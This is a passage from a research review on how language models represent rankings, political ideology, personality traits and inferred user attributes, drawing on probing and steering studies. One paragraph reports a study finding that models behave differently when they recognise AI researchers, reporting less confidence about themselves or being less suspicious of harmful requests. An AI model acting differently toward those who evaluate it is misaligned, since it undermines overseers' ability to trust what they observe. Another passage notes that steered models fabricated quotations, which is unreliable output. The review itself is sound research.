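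In a second version, the sixth team beat the fourth, even though the fourth beat the fifth and the fifth beat the sixth. No single scale can represent such a loop, so a model has to memorise at least one of those results. Models generally stayed above chance when comparing teams within the top three or within the bottom three. They were much less reliable when comparing a top-three team with a bottom-three team, and some were wrong more often than not. Cheng and Lippl's theory predicts this, because the loop lowers the scores just above it and raises those just below it. In the worst case, the third team falls below the seventh. Real results contain many upsets, so one surprising result could distort a model's ranking of people who weren't involved in it.

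### Chess players' skill

An early study of how language models represent a person's ability used chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small models on 16 million online games, written as lists of moves. Their only training task was to predict the next character. An estimate of the players' skill helps with that task, because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position.

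Karvonen trained a probe to tell players with an Elo rating below 1550 from those rated above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time for the larger model and 69.3 percent for an untrained copy. Leaving out players rated in between made the task easier. When a probe predicted the rating itself, its average error was 150 points for a trained model and 215 for an untrained one, partly because most players had similar ratings.

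Karvonen also changed the activations. One kind of "skill vector" was the average activations from 2,000 games by strong players minus the average from 2,000 games by weak players. Karvonen had the larger model play the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program, with and without such vectors. From the normal starting position, adding a skill vector raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, while subtracting one cut it to 11.9 percent. After 20 random opening moves, adding one raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 percent, possibly because random moves look like poor play and the model continues as a poor player would unless the vector raises its estimate of the player's skill.

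These results are good evidence that the model estimated skill and used the estimate. But the model inferred skill from moves and was given no comparative statements about the players. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, much like Bradley–Terry scores, but the model did not need to combine results from different games.

### Politicians' ideology

Politicians are a convenient test of what models know about real people, because political scientists already score them. DW-NOMINATE, the best-known scale in the United States, uses lawmakers' votes to place them between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative). *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) derived ideology scores from a language model's answers. These scores correlated highly with DW-NOMINATE and predicted people's judgments of senators better than it did. Some senators vote against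 their own party because they are more extreme than it is. DW-NOMINATE places them nearer the centre, while the language model's scores place them at the ends of the scale.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for such scores in activations. They asked three open models for a statement by each of 552 politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and trained a separate linear probe on each attention head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. In each model, the best probe's predictions for politicians left out of its training had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the actual scores, compared with about 0.15 when Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores. More flexible probes did about equally well.

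Party membership alone could explain a correlation that high. If the two parties were equal in size and did not overlap on the scale, which is nearly true of recent Congresses, giving every Democrat one score and every Republican another would produce a rank correlation of 0.87. To show that a model's scores capture more than party membership, a researcher would need to report the correlation within each party.

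Two further results show that the probes had found more than memorised scores for individual names. When the models wrote as 400 news outlets, the same probes predicted the outlets' political slant, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. Adding the probes' directions to the models' activations also made their essays on issues such as abortion more liberal or more conservative. The correlation between the amount added and the essays' slant was 0.61 for Llama-2 and about 0.4 for the other two models.

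Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the probing with newer Llama and Qwen models and obtained similar correlations, including for Congresses from 1999 to 2005. For 695 members of the European Parliament, the best correlations were only 0.42 to 0.67. These members served in the same period, so the age of the data can't explain the gap. Nourji suggests that the models may have seen less English text about European members, or that European politics may fit the American scale poorly.

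Nourji also asked the models to spell American lawmakers' names backwards. Probes still predicted the lawmakers' ideology, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, so a real name can trigger political associations even in a task unrelated to politics.

Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied the ideology directions to other political tasks. According to Nourji's summary, the directions carried over to detecting bias but not to simulating voting preferences.

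A model can also infer someone's politics from their writing. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The cross-validated probe scores a Republican's tweet as more Republican than a Democrat's about 94 percent of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right for 64 percent of tweets. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the activations contain more political information than the model's answers reveal.

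When Tam steered the model one way along the probe's direction, it completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for fairer coverage. When steered the other way, it completed the phrase with a warning to taxpayers. The effects were uneven, as steering to the right on repealing Obamacare still produced an argument against repeal. The model also invented quotations from real politicians and organisations on the side it was steered towards, so the direction evidently affects which sources the model cites as well as the opinions it expresses.

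### Birth years and other numbers

Birth years are a cleaner test than ideology because a label such as party membership can't substitute for the exact year. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) found directions in models' activations for numeric facts such as birth year. Moving the activations along the birth-year direction made the model give an earlier or later year, depending on the sign and size of the change.

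*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) extended this to comparisons. A few directions in the activations were enough to predict birth years and other numerical facts, with a goodness of fit above 0.8. Changing the activations along these directions affected the models' comparisons more than random changes did, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. This is close to the stored-score account of two known people, since the model appears to hold a number for each and use the numbers to compare them.

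The study excluded items that the model had compared incorrectly, so it covers only cases in which the comparison worked. A model may not use a number it has stored, as Lehmann and colleagues' river comparisons showed.

### Do traits share one good–bad axis?

A statement that Priya learns software faster than Tom might also make her seem kinder or more honest. Psychologists call this spread of a good impression from one trait to others the halo effect. A language model could show it if it judged all traits along one good–bad axis. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2023) gives some reason to expect such an axis, since it found that a single direction mostly captured whether a text was positive or negative.

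*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) found a richer structure for personality. Its human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. For each of 385 scales, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play characters from opposite ends of the scale responding to the same situations. They then subtracted the average activations for one end from those for the other to get a direction for that scale.

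Geng and colleagues then compared which traits went together in the ratings and in the model. The two patterns correlated at 0.77, or 0.71 after they removed pairs of near-synonyms. Two main axes accounted for 59 percent of the variation in the model's trait directions. The larger, at 37 percent, resembled competence and included knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy. The other, at 22 percent, resembled warmth and included friendly–unfriendly and kind–cruel.

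This is evidence against a single good–bad axis, but it doesn't rule out halo effects between competence and warmth, because the statistical method always produces axes at right angles and an individual trait can lie partly along both. The prompts named well-known characters whom the volunteers had rated, so some of the agreement may reflect the model's knowledge of those characters. On 220 traits that allowed a comparison, removing the names lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64. Geng and colleagues studied one model and did not test whether it uses these directions to judge people.

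They did test whether they could use the directions to rate 256 other characters from their lines of dialogue. The typical correlation with human ratings across all the traits was 0.33. Some errors arose because the way characters talk does not always match their personality. For example, Denny Crane, an absent-minded television lawyer, seemed focused and precise because he speaks confidently.

In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models 816 Chinese volunteers' answers to a 20-item personality questionnaire and asked the models to predict each person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress and resilience. The models reproduced the pattern of correlations between traits, but every model tested exaggerated it to some degree. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were typically 1.42 times as strong as in the human data.

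Liu and colleagues argue that the models filter out the random error in people's answers. The task could also cause part of the exaggeration. Predictions based on the same 20 answers omit anything those answers do not reveal, which makes the predicted traits more alike than the real ones.

Some spread from one trait to another is reasonable because many traits are correlated. Suppose two traits have a correlation of 0.30 and follow bell curves, and Ana leads Ben by one standard deviation on the first. She then has a 59 percent chance of also leading on the second. Multiplying the correlation by 1.42 raises that chance to 63 percent. The error in one comparison is small, but a model that makes it for every trait would describe Ana as more uniformly impressive than she is.

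None of these studies gave a model a comparison on one trait and asked about another. A researcher could test this directly by telling a model only that Brell learns software faster than Tovin, then asking who is more diligent and who is kinder. If the model treats competence and warmth as largely separate, the statement should affect its answer about diligence more than its answer about kindness. If it uses a single good–bad axis, the statement should affect both answers about equally. The researcher would also need to know how these traits correlate in real people to judge how much of the effect is justified.

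## Comparisons given only in the prompt: a stored score or step-by-step look-up

When a user describes colleagues in a chat, the model usually has no scores for them in its weights. It can build scores while reading the message, or go back to the comparisons when the user asks a question. Small transformers can learn to do either. Most of the evidence from large language models supports look-up, but it comes from tidy lists in which no two statements contradict each other.

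### The same kind of network can learn either method

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* compares networks that learned one fixed order in their weights with networks that were given a new order in every prompt. For the second group, each prompt was based on a random ranking of seven images of handwritten characters. It listed every pair of neighbours in that ranking, with a label showing which character ranked higher. During training, every question was about one of the listed pairs.

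These networks answered the training questions almost perfectly. They did no better than chance on pairs that were not neighbours, such as the second and fourth characters, except when the pair included the first or last character. Those pairs need no inference.

The networks had learned to match and copy, using what researchers call an induction circuit. Attention heads in the first layer passed information from each token to the next, so the activations at a label also reflected the pair before it. Heads in the second layer then found the label that had earlier followed the pair in the question and copied it. This is the simplest form of look-up, since it can retrieve "Tom is faster than Marek" but can't combine it with another statement.

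The network's design did not force this outcome. When training also included questions about non-neighbouring pairs, the networks learned to infer the order of such pairs from the prompt. Their accuracy showed no symbolic distance effect, so a model can make transitive inferences without showing the pattern either account predicts.

A third group of networks first learned linear regression. Each prompt gave twelve examples of inputs and outputs related by a hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. This task involved no ranking, but without further training the networks could order non-neighbouring characters from the comparisons in a prompt. They were more accurate on pairs that were further apart. The main direction of variation in their activations arranged pairs by distance and accounted for 72 percent of the variation. The researchers found no induction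 circuit.

The explanation is that a linear rule gives each item its own contribution. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors for two characters, the rule predicts the label as

label ≈ w₁·xᵢ + w₂·xⱼ

The prompt lists every pair in both orders with opposite labels, so the simplest rule that fits has w₂ = −w₁. The prediction is then w₁·xᵢ − w₁·xⱼ, the difference between two scores.

Language models train on text that includes tables, measurements and sums, so they may have learned something similar. The same study tested seven of them on orders such as goldfish, dolphin, whale, telling them to imagine the items on either a number line or a circle. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately. All but the smallest were more accurate with the number line, especially when the stated order contradicted real sizes. But a circle is a misleading hint for a ranking and could lower accuracy whichever method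 a model uses. The study did not examine these models' activations.

In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) offer a way to separate building a score from using one. They added new tokens to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and trained only the vectors for those tokens, on statements about which was smaller. Accuracy rose with the distance between items. The existing layers could therefore compare items whose vectors contained the right information. When the comparisons appeared in the prompt instead, with letters in place of the new tokens, both models did worse on most tests, and Mistral failed on transitive inference.

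This suggests that the difficulty with strangers lies mainly in building the scores. The comparison is imperfect, because the version that worked was also trained on negated statements about distant pairs, such as that the fifth item is not smaller than the second. The order in the vectors could have come from those statements as well as from neighbouring pairs.

### Eleven people in order of height

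Russin and colleagues ran the largest test of language models on this question, using 22 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, they put eleven people with common English names, such as Bob and Sue, in a random order of height. They then listed the ten comparisons between neighbours in that order, shuffled and written in the form "Bob > Mike", and explained that the symbol means "is taller". The model had to judge whether a statement about two of the people was true. A second version replaced the people with invented cities ordered by population.

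Some models did better on people near the ends of the row, so the researchers asked only about the inner seven. This gave distances from one to six. They tested every pair with one true statement and one false one, so a model that always said "true" would be right half the time.

The paper gives two counts that look inconsistent, 15 of 18 models in the main text and 15 of 22 in the appendix, but they measure different things. The main-text count, given earlier, covers models whose accuracy fell with distance on the prompt-only questions and rose with distance on familiar orders, such as countries by population. It uses the trend across all six distances and omits four models that were at chance on the familiar orders. The appendix includes every model but compares only the shortest distance with the longest. In 15 of the 22, accuracy on the prompt-only questions was lower at the longest distance.

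The appendix count covers the right set of models for questions about strangers in a chat, because a model's ignorance of populations is no reason to exclude it from a test about people's heights. But the count is weaker evidence. If accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall in each model, there would be about a 7 percent chance of a fall in at least 15 of the 22, and models from the same family are not independent. The trend across all distances uses more of the data. It is fair to conclude that most of these models showed the look-up pattern when they answered immediately, but several did not.

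Forty volunteers showed the same contrast. They learned the order in which imaginary aliens preferred seven objects, then answered questions about that order from memory and about new orders from clues on the screen. With new orders, accuracy fell as the two objects got further apart in rank, and answer times rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to about 15 seconds for the most distant pair. With the learned order, accuracy rose with distance and answers took between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds.

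### How much reasoning a pair needs

The researchers also let the language models reason in writing for up to 1,024 tokens. For each distance, they found the smallest token limit at which a model reached 90 percent of its best accuracy. In 18 of the 19 models with usable estimates, this limit increased with distance and was higher than for familiar orders.

They then read the reasoning of Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. Comparing two people who are d steps apart requires d − 1 combinations of statements, such as turning "A > B" and "B > C" into "A > C". On the questions about heights, both models wrote out at least 90 percent of the necessary combinations within 512 tokens. This is direct evidence that the models process the comparisons one after another, at least when they can write out their reasoning.

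But written steps don't always determine the answer. In one trial with American states, Qwen3-32B reached the correct conclusion in its reasoning, then contradicted it in its final answer. The link between distance and the number of steps also depends on how a model reasons. Small networks that had learned to copy the relevant statements needed more steps for distant pairs, while those that had learned to write the accumulated conclusion at each step needed slightly fewer.

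Russin and colleagues expect look-up to need less computation because it takes fewer steps. With nine people, a complete ranking requires all eight comparisons before the first answer, while following the chain takes about 2.7 steps for an average question about the inner seven. But this argument assumes that each list comes with a single question. A finished ranking answers each question in one step, so Q questions take 8 + Q steps with a ranking and about 2.7Q steps with look-up. With five or more questions, the ranking takes fewer steps in total. A manager discussing the same team for an afternoon may well ask more than five questions, whereas each prompt in these experiments contained only one.

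A language model also has to process every comparison before it reaches the question, whichever method it uses, which makes the fall in accuracy more surprising. Russin and colleagues suggest that a model's fixed number of layers may limit how many statements it can combine before it writes anything, or that models rarely learn to combine them in one pass.

### When the prompt contradicts training

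The people in the height test had no known order, so the models had to rely on the comparisons in the prompt. With familiar items, a model can also use what it learned in training. Russin and colleagues gave the 22 models real items on five scales, including the populations of countries and the weights of animals. The comparisons matched the true order, reversed it or shuffled it, and the researchers instructed the models in the prompt to use only those comparisons.

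Immediate answers were more accurate for matching orders than for reversed ones in 81 of the 110 combinations of model and scale. This interference was greater where a model was more accurate about the true order. Reasoning reduced the interference, and 1,024 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy on reversed orders by at least 10 percentage points over immediate answers in 89 of the 110 combinations.

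Knowledge stored in the model's weights can also enter its reasoning. In one trial with a reversed order of American states, Qwen2.5-32B connected two correct chains by claiming that Texas has more people than Kansas. The claim is true, but it was not in the prompt, and it led the model to the wrong answer.

People made similar mistakes in an experiment about the weights of animals. When the statements ranked the animals in a shuffled order, volunteers chose correctly on 83 to 87 percent of non-neighbouring pairs whose stated order matched their real order, but on only 56 to 61 percent of those whose stated order did not.

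For people described in a chat, the corresponding knowledge would often be a stereotype. If a user writes that the receptionist understands the contract better than the lawyer, the model's associations with the two jobs could conflict with that statement. Russin and colleagues did not test this, and common first names are a poor substitute for jobs. Their results suggest that a test should include such conflicts and measure immediate answers separately from answers after reasoning.

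### Erasing ranks and disabling heads

Unlike accuracy alone, the interventions on Qwen3-32B described earlier show which parts of the model an answer depends on. Erasing a rank direction impaired answers from memory, while disabling heads that read the comparisons impaired answers the model reasoned out from the prompt. Disabling 32 of the model's 4,096 heads lowered accuracy on both the height questions and the reversed orders.

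The two kinds of answer therefore depend on largely separate parts of the model. These interventions can't show whether Qwen3-32B also has scores for the people in a prompt, because the researchers fitted the rank direction to countries, cities and states ordered by population. If the model represented Bob's and Sue's heights along another direction, erasing the population direction would leave those scores intact. The probes for digits, months and sizes described earlier did find nearly unrelated directions.

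The experiments also measured the interventions' effect on height-question accuracy only after 1,024 tokens of reasoning, by which point the model had usually written out the chain, so they could have missed a score that influenced quick answers. A better test would fit a direction to the names in many prompts, erase it at every name, and require an immediate answer.

Even for familiar places, the direction explains only part of the model's behaviour. Reversing it in small networks reversed their answers, but reversing it in Qwen3-32B did not push accuracy below chance. Writing an unrelated order along it shifted Qwen3-32B's immediate answers only slightly towards that order. The model evidently needs the information along this direction to compare populations, but a researcher can't use it to set a place's rank at will.

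### Order of mention

Look-up requires the model to find the right statement. Zhou's experiments, described earlier, suggest that models do this mainly by order of mention. In a list that begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", a question about Freya moves the activations to a state that corresponds to "second fact".

The main evidence comes from moving this state between texts. For each pair of positions, Zhou averaged the difference in activations over many lists, then added that average to the model's activations on a question about a new list. For example, adding the difference between the first and second facts to a question about Petra should change the answer to "amaranth".

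| Change to the activations after the question | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the average difference from other lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Replace them with those from a question about another list | 80.9% | 72.0% | 51.3% |
| Add a random vector of the same length | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the food at the intended position in the new list. With the replacement method, the model rarely gave the complete answer from the list that supplied the activations. The activations evidently encoded a position, and the model took the food at that position from the new text. The effect was weaker in short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, at 44.5 percent for Qwen and 14.0 percent for Llama.

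Zhou also tested whether the activations depend on the order of the facts or the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In each model, the activations after a question about Carol were closer to those usual for a second fact than to those usual for a third fact in at least 96 percent of cases.

A probe can mistake order of mention for rank when faster people are mentioned first, as they are in the billing message. Steering along that probe's direction could also change the answer, because the model would respond as if it had been given a different statement.

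The spacing would also look plausible. In lists of up to eight facts, Zhou found that the states for successive positions get closer together along the list, and that the first fact is the easiest to reach. If the text starts with the top person, that person would appear far from the rest, much as items near the ends of a learned order are spaced more widely.

Swapping the order of the sentences can distinguish between the two explanations. The swap changes nobody's speed, so a true direction for speed should stay about the same, with a cosine near 1 between the original and swapped versions. In lists of two facts, however, the swap largely reversed Zhou's difference vectors. The cosine was −0.93 in Qwen, −0.82 in Gemma and −0.85 in Llama, where −1 means an exact reversal.

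A researcher can apply this test to the people at either end of a row, since each appears in only one comparison. People in the middle appear in two, and Zhou did not study questions that require several facts. Order of mention probably does not explain the fall in accuracy that Russin and colleagues observed, because they shuffled the comparisons in every prompt.

### Grids and rings in the activations

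There is also evidence that a language model's activations can take on a structure that exists only in the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "opera", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the sequence of words visited on a random walk across the grid, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before.

Park and colleagues then averaged the recent activations for each word and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. After about 1,400 words, the plot resembled the grid. A similar experiment used pairs of neighbouring words from a ring of ten, and the plot became a ring. The arrangement settled shortly before the model became good at predicting which words could come next. They concluded that the model had learned the structure from the prompt and reorganised its activations to match.

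If a model can assemble a ring from neighbouring pairs, it might also assemble a ranking from statements such as "Tom is faster than Marek". But a walk of 1,400 words crosses each of the grid's 24 links about 58 times, while the billing message states each comparison once. A ranking also depends on which person comes out ahead, whereas the links in a grid or ring have no direction.

When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a new ring, the two largest directions of variation still showed the calendar order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Yet the model learned to predict the new neighbours. A researcher who looks only at the largest directions could miss an order that the prompt supplies.

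Simple copying can explain much of the result without any reorganisation. Some attention heads carry information from each word to the next, and others find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Together they form an induction circuit like the one in the small networks above. A model with this circuit can predict valid next words without representing the shape of the grid.

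Experiments that disable these heads in Llama-3.1-8B support this explanation. Disabling the 32 heads that best match earlier occurrences made the model much less accurate at predicting next words, the ability the grid supposedly provides, but the plot still resembled the grid. Disabling the heads that carry information from the previous word damaged both the accuracy and the grid.

The grid in the plot may be a by-product of mixing. If the heads mix part of the previous word's vector into each word's vector, then over a long walk each vector picks up something from all its neighbours. Sixteen random vectors form a recognisable grid after one step in which each takes on the average of its neighbours. This account is incomplete, because the heads mix words from the start of the text, but the grid appears only after hundreds of words.

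The same arithmetic applies to a row of people. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan and Eve stand in that order, and their vectors start out equal in length and at right angles to one another. If we add to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors, the five people fall at 1, 0.78, 0, −0.78 and −1 along the main direction of variation. This is the correct order, but the calculation used only who appears beside whom, so it would produce the same line if every "faster" became "slower".

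A plot of activations from one text is therefore poor evidence of a latent score. The probes described earlier are somewhat better evidence, because they must use a single direction for many texts with new names, whereas mixing produces a different direction for each set of names and does not determine which end is the top. Replacing "faster" with "slower" throughout a text is another useful check, since a real score should change sign.

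### Noisy, repeated and conflicting comparisons

All of these experiments used clean information. Russin and colleagues stated each comparison between neighbours once, and no two statements in a prompt conflicted. Each of Zhou's questions concerned a single fact, and the grids contained no rankings. Real descriptions of people include upsets, repetition and disagreement. The tug-of-war texts discussed earlier contain upsets, but that research measured only answers. None of these studies tests a model's activations on noisy comparisons of people.

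Noisy comparisons make look-up harder because they don't give the model a single consistent chain to follow. In the five-colleague example, Eve and Ana each win half of their comparisons, Ana beats Ben 75 percent of the time, Ben beats Chloe 75 percent of the time, and Chloe and Dan each win half of theirs. Suppose a model picks one statement at random for each of these four links. All four statements favour the person nearer Eve with probability 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 14 percent, and all four favour the person nearer Dan 1.6 percent of the time. Otherwise the statements conflict and the model has to guess, so it would rank Eve above Dan 56 percent of the time.

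With twelve statements and a standard normal prior, the reference probability is 57 percent. A model that picks one statement per link would give 56 percent, so the two methods are indistinguishable. With ten times as many statements in the same proportions, the most probable scores give Eve an 82 percent chance, while the model that picks one statement per link would stay at 56 percent because the proportions it samples from are unchanged.

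A model that reasons at length could do a more careful look-up. It could count the statements for each pair, treat even splits as ties, and conclude that Eve is faster. Its answer would agree with the reference score even if it had stored nothing before the question. Only tests of what the model stores before the question, such as those described earlier, could distinguish this look-up from a stored score.

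Repeating a comparison is a simpler way to distinguish the two methods. If a user complains four times that Marek is slower than Tom, the repeats add no new link, so a model that follows the chain should rank Marek against everyone else as it did after the first complaint. A model that revises a score with each sentence could lower Marek's score a little each time, which would make it more confident that he is slower than Priya, or than colleagues the complaints never mention.

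## What models infer about the person typing

A user who complains about Marek also reveals something about themselves. The user model is the information about the user that is in a language model's activations and affects its replies. Evidence for a user model has to come from interventions as well as probes, as it does for scores for other people.

### Four attributes of the user

In the influential early paper *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta. The probes estimated a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and a dashboard beside the chat showed the estimates and let users change them. Real conversations labelled with these traits were hard to find, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate 13,900 synthetic ones. The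 prompts gave the imaginary user a trait, such as a gender, and asked for a conversation that reflected it.

The team trained two kinds of probe. Reading probes used the activations at the last token of a sentence added after the user's last message, such as "I think the age of this user is". Control probes used the activations at the end of the user's message. The best reading probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time on conversations left out of training, and the best control probes were right 91 to 96 percent of the time.

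Those figures are weaker evidence of a user model than they seemed, because the wording of the conversations predicts the attributes about as well. In October 2026, Garg trained a simple classifier, without using a language model, on the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations. It was right 92 to 98 percent of the time on whole conversations and 91 to 98 percent on the user's messages alone.

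| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Words alone | Steering success, control probe | Steering success, reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 93% | 80% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 97% | 93% |

All four reading probes have accuracies within the word classifier's margin of error, and all four control probes are less accurate than the classifier. Some of the clues the classifier uses come from the writing style of the model that invented the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent.

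Chen and colleagues found that their probes generally became more accurate in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. But a probe that detected only words could show the same rise, because early layers have had little chance to bring words from the rest of the conversation to the last token. Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's creators, said in a talk that although the probe classifies someone who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce" as wealthy, it may be capturing an attribute of the words and not of the user. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model, because the invented users were supposed to reveal the attribute.

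The interventions are better evidence. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they generated one reply while steering the activations towards one value of the attribute, such as high socioeconomic status, and another while steering towards the opposite value. GPT-4 then judged which reply was which and was right 80 to 100 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, Llama-2-Chat suggested both direct and connecting flights before steering. When steered towards low status, it said there were no direct flights.

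Steering Llama-2-Chat's activations along certain directions changes its replies as an inferred attribute would, so that part of the original claim stands. Steering alone does not show that ordinary conversations move the activations along those directions. Causal mediation analysis addresses this by estimating how much of a cue's effect on the reply passes through a particular part of the model. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up on several open models, Chen, Wu and colleagues report that such an analysis supports a causal role for the user model.

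### Names, jobs and small changes of style

Training a probe on one kind of evidence and testing it on another makes it less likely that the probe succeeds by recognizing wording alone. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on 2,500 synthetic messages in which users stated their gender, race and class. Each message also mentioned someone who differed from the user, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the probes had to separate the user from other people. The researchers then tested the same probes on messages that gave only a name, a job or a preference. A classifier that only counted words such as "woman" would have had little evidence to use in those messages.

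The probes still worked. The probe on Magistral 24B, a French model, correctly ranked a user with a typically female first name against one with a typically male first name 98.9 percent of the time. The figure was 98.4 percent for pairs with one surname most common among Black Americans and one most common among white Americans.

The probes also gave graded readings, although they were trained on only two categories. The class probe was trained only on users who called themselves rich or poor, but its readings for jobs tended to rise with the jobs' wages. The rank correlation was 0.70 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but only 0.43 for Magistral and 0.40 for Qwen3-14B. Gender readings correlated more strongly with the share of women in each job, at 0.79 to 0.87 across these three models.

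Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used a survey in which 398 Americans had rated 59 items, including sports, foods and vehicles, on scales of gender, race and class. GPT-OSS's readings put 80 percent of pairs in the same order as people did on gender and race, and 68 percent on class, where guessing would give 50 percent. For class, agreement was 89 percent on vehicles but only 53 percent on music and 51 percent on clothes, so a reading that works for one kind of cue may be useless for another.

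A message's style, as well as its content, affects what a model infers about the user. Researchers can identify which features matter by changing one at a time and measuring how much the inference changes. In 520 such edits of messages to Llama-3.2-3B in 2026, adding a single emoji changed the inferred gender from male to female in 15 percent of the relevant messages. More complex grammar tended to raise the inferred level of education.

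These readings should be compared with the baseline for a neutral question, which already gave a 0.94 probability that the writer was male. "As a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and "As a mum of three" lowered it to about 0.50. On the log-odds scale that Bradley–Terry scores use, each phrase moved the reading by about 2.75, in opposite directions, although the change in probability was much larger for "mum". A "50 percent male" reading for a mother therefore reflects a strong default towards male as well as the evidence in her message.

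A name can also identify a specific person. Coding assistants such as Claude Code put the user's email address in the prompt, and models can recognise some authors from their writing alone. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can behave differently when they recognise certain AI researchers. For example, they may report less confidence about their own behaviour, or be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. With such users, models can draw on what they learned about the person in training as well as on the conversation.

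### When stereotypes override the user's own statement

Chen and colleagues' invented conversations often conveyed the user's attributes through stereotypes, so it is hard to tell the effect of a stereotype from that of a plain statement. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated the two effects by building conversations from templates. A simulated user either stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status at the start or gave no such information. The user then made six rounds of requests, either neutral or stereotypical of a particular group, about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions and included "no information" as a possible answer.

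When users had not stated their race but mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified them as Asian 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent in neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 24.6 percent, compared with zero in neutral conversations.

When asked questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 percent of the time. But when the user asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A direct question can therefore miss an inference that affects other replies.

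Stating one's group at the start helped, but did not always prevent wrong inferences. When a user's later interests fitted stereotypes of another gender, the probe on Llama predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. The problem was more widespread with Gemma. For several groups, including non-binary and white users, its probe predicted the group whose stereotypes the interests matched in 56 to 74 percent of conversations, and the stated group in 24 to 39 percent.

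The statement always came before the stereotypes in these conversations, so they show that later hints can override an earlier statement. Placing the statement last would test whether a model also ignores a user who corrects it.

The probes may also have misclassified some conversations, since they were trained only on short introductions. Even in neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma shifted towards classifying users as children. But Neplenbroek and colleagues also found an effect of gender stereotypes without using a probe, by measuring the probability the models assigned to each group's name as the next word after "I think the gender of this user is".

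Steering towards the group a user had stated largely corrected the models. By the end of the conversation, that group was the most likely completion in more than 77 percent of cases. When users had not stated a group, steering towards "no information" made the models' stories and recommendations mention the stereotyped group even more often. Replacing an inference with a known fact seems easier than removing the inference.

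### Transluce's decoder

The user's true attributes may be the wrong labels for a probe, because a model that mistakes a woman for a man will reply as if she were a man. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce instead use the model's "revealed belief" as the label, meaning what its replies assume about the user. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan. They have another language model judge what each reply assumes, then average the judgments.

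They used these revealed beliefs to train a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations:

1. They generated system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation, each revealing one attribute of the user, such as how often the user exercises. They paired each with a question that the attribute should affect, such as how many calories to eat.
2. They ran Llama-3.1 on the pairs and kept those for which the replies revealed the intended value, and did so more strongly than without the system prompt. This left 78,964 examples for the version with 8 billion parameters.
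3. They recorded the activations at the user's question and left out those at the system prompt, so that the decoder could not simply read the answer there.
4. They gave a copy of the same model a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question about the user, replaced the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones, and trained the copy to answer.

The fourth step follows *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which introduced this way of asking open-ended questions about activations. A linear probe can predict only the attribute it was trained on, while the decoder can also answer questions about attributes left out of its training.

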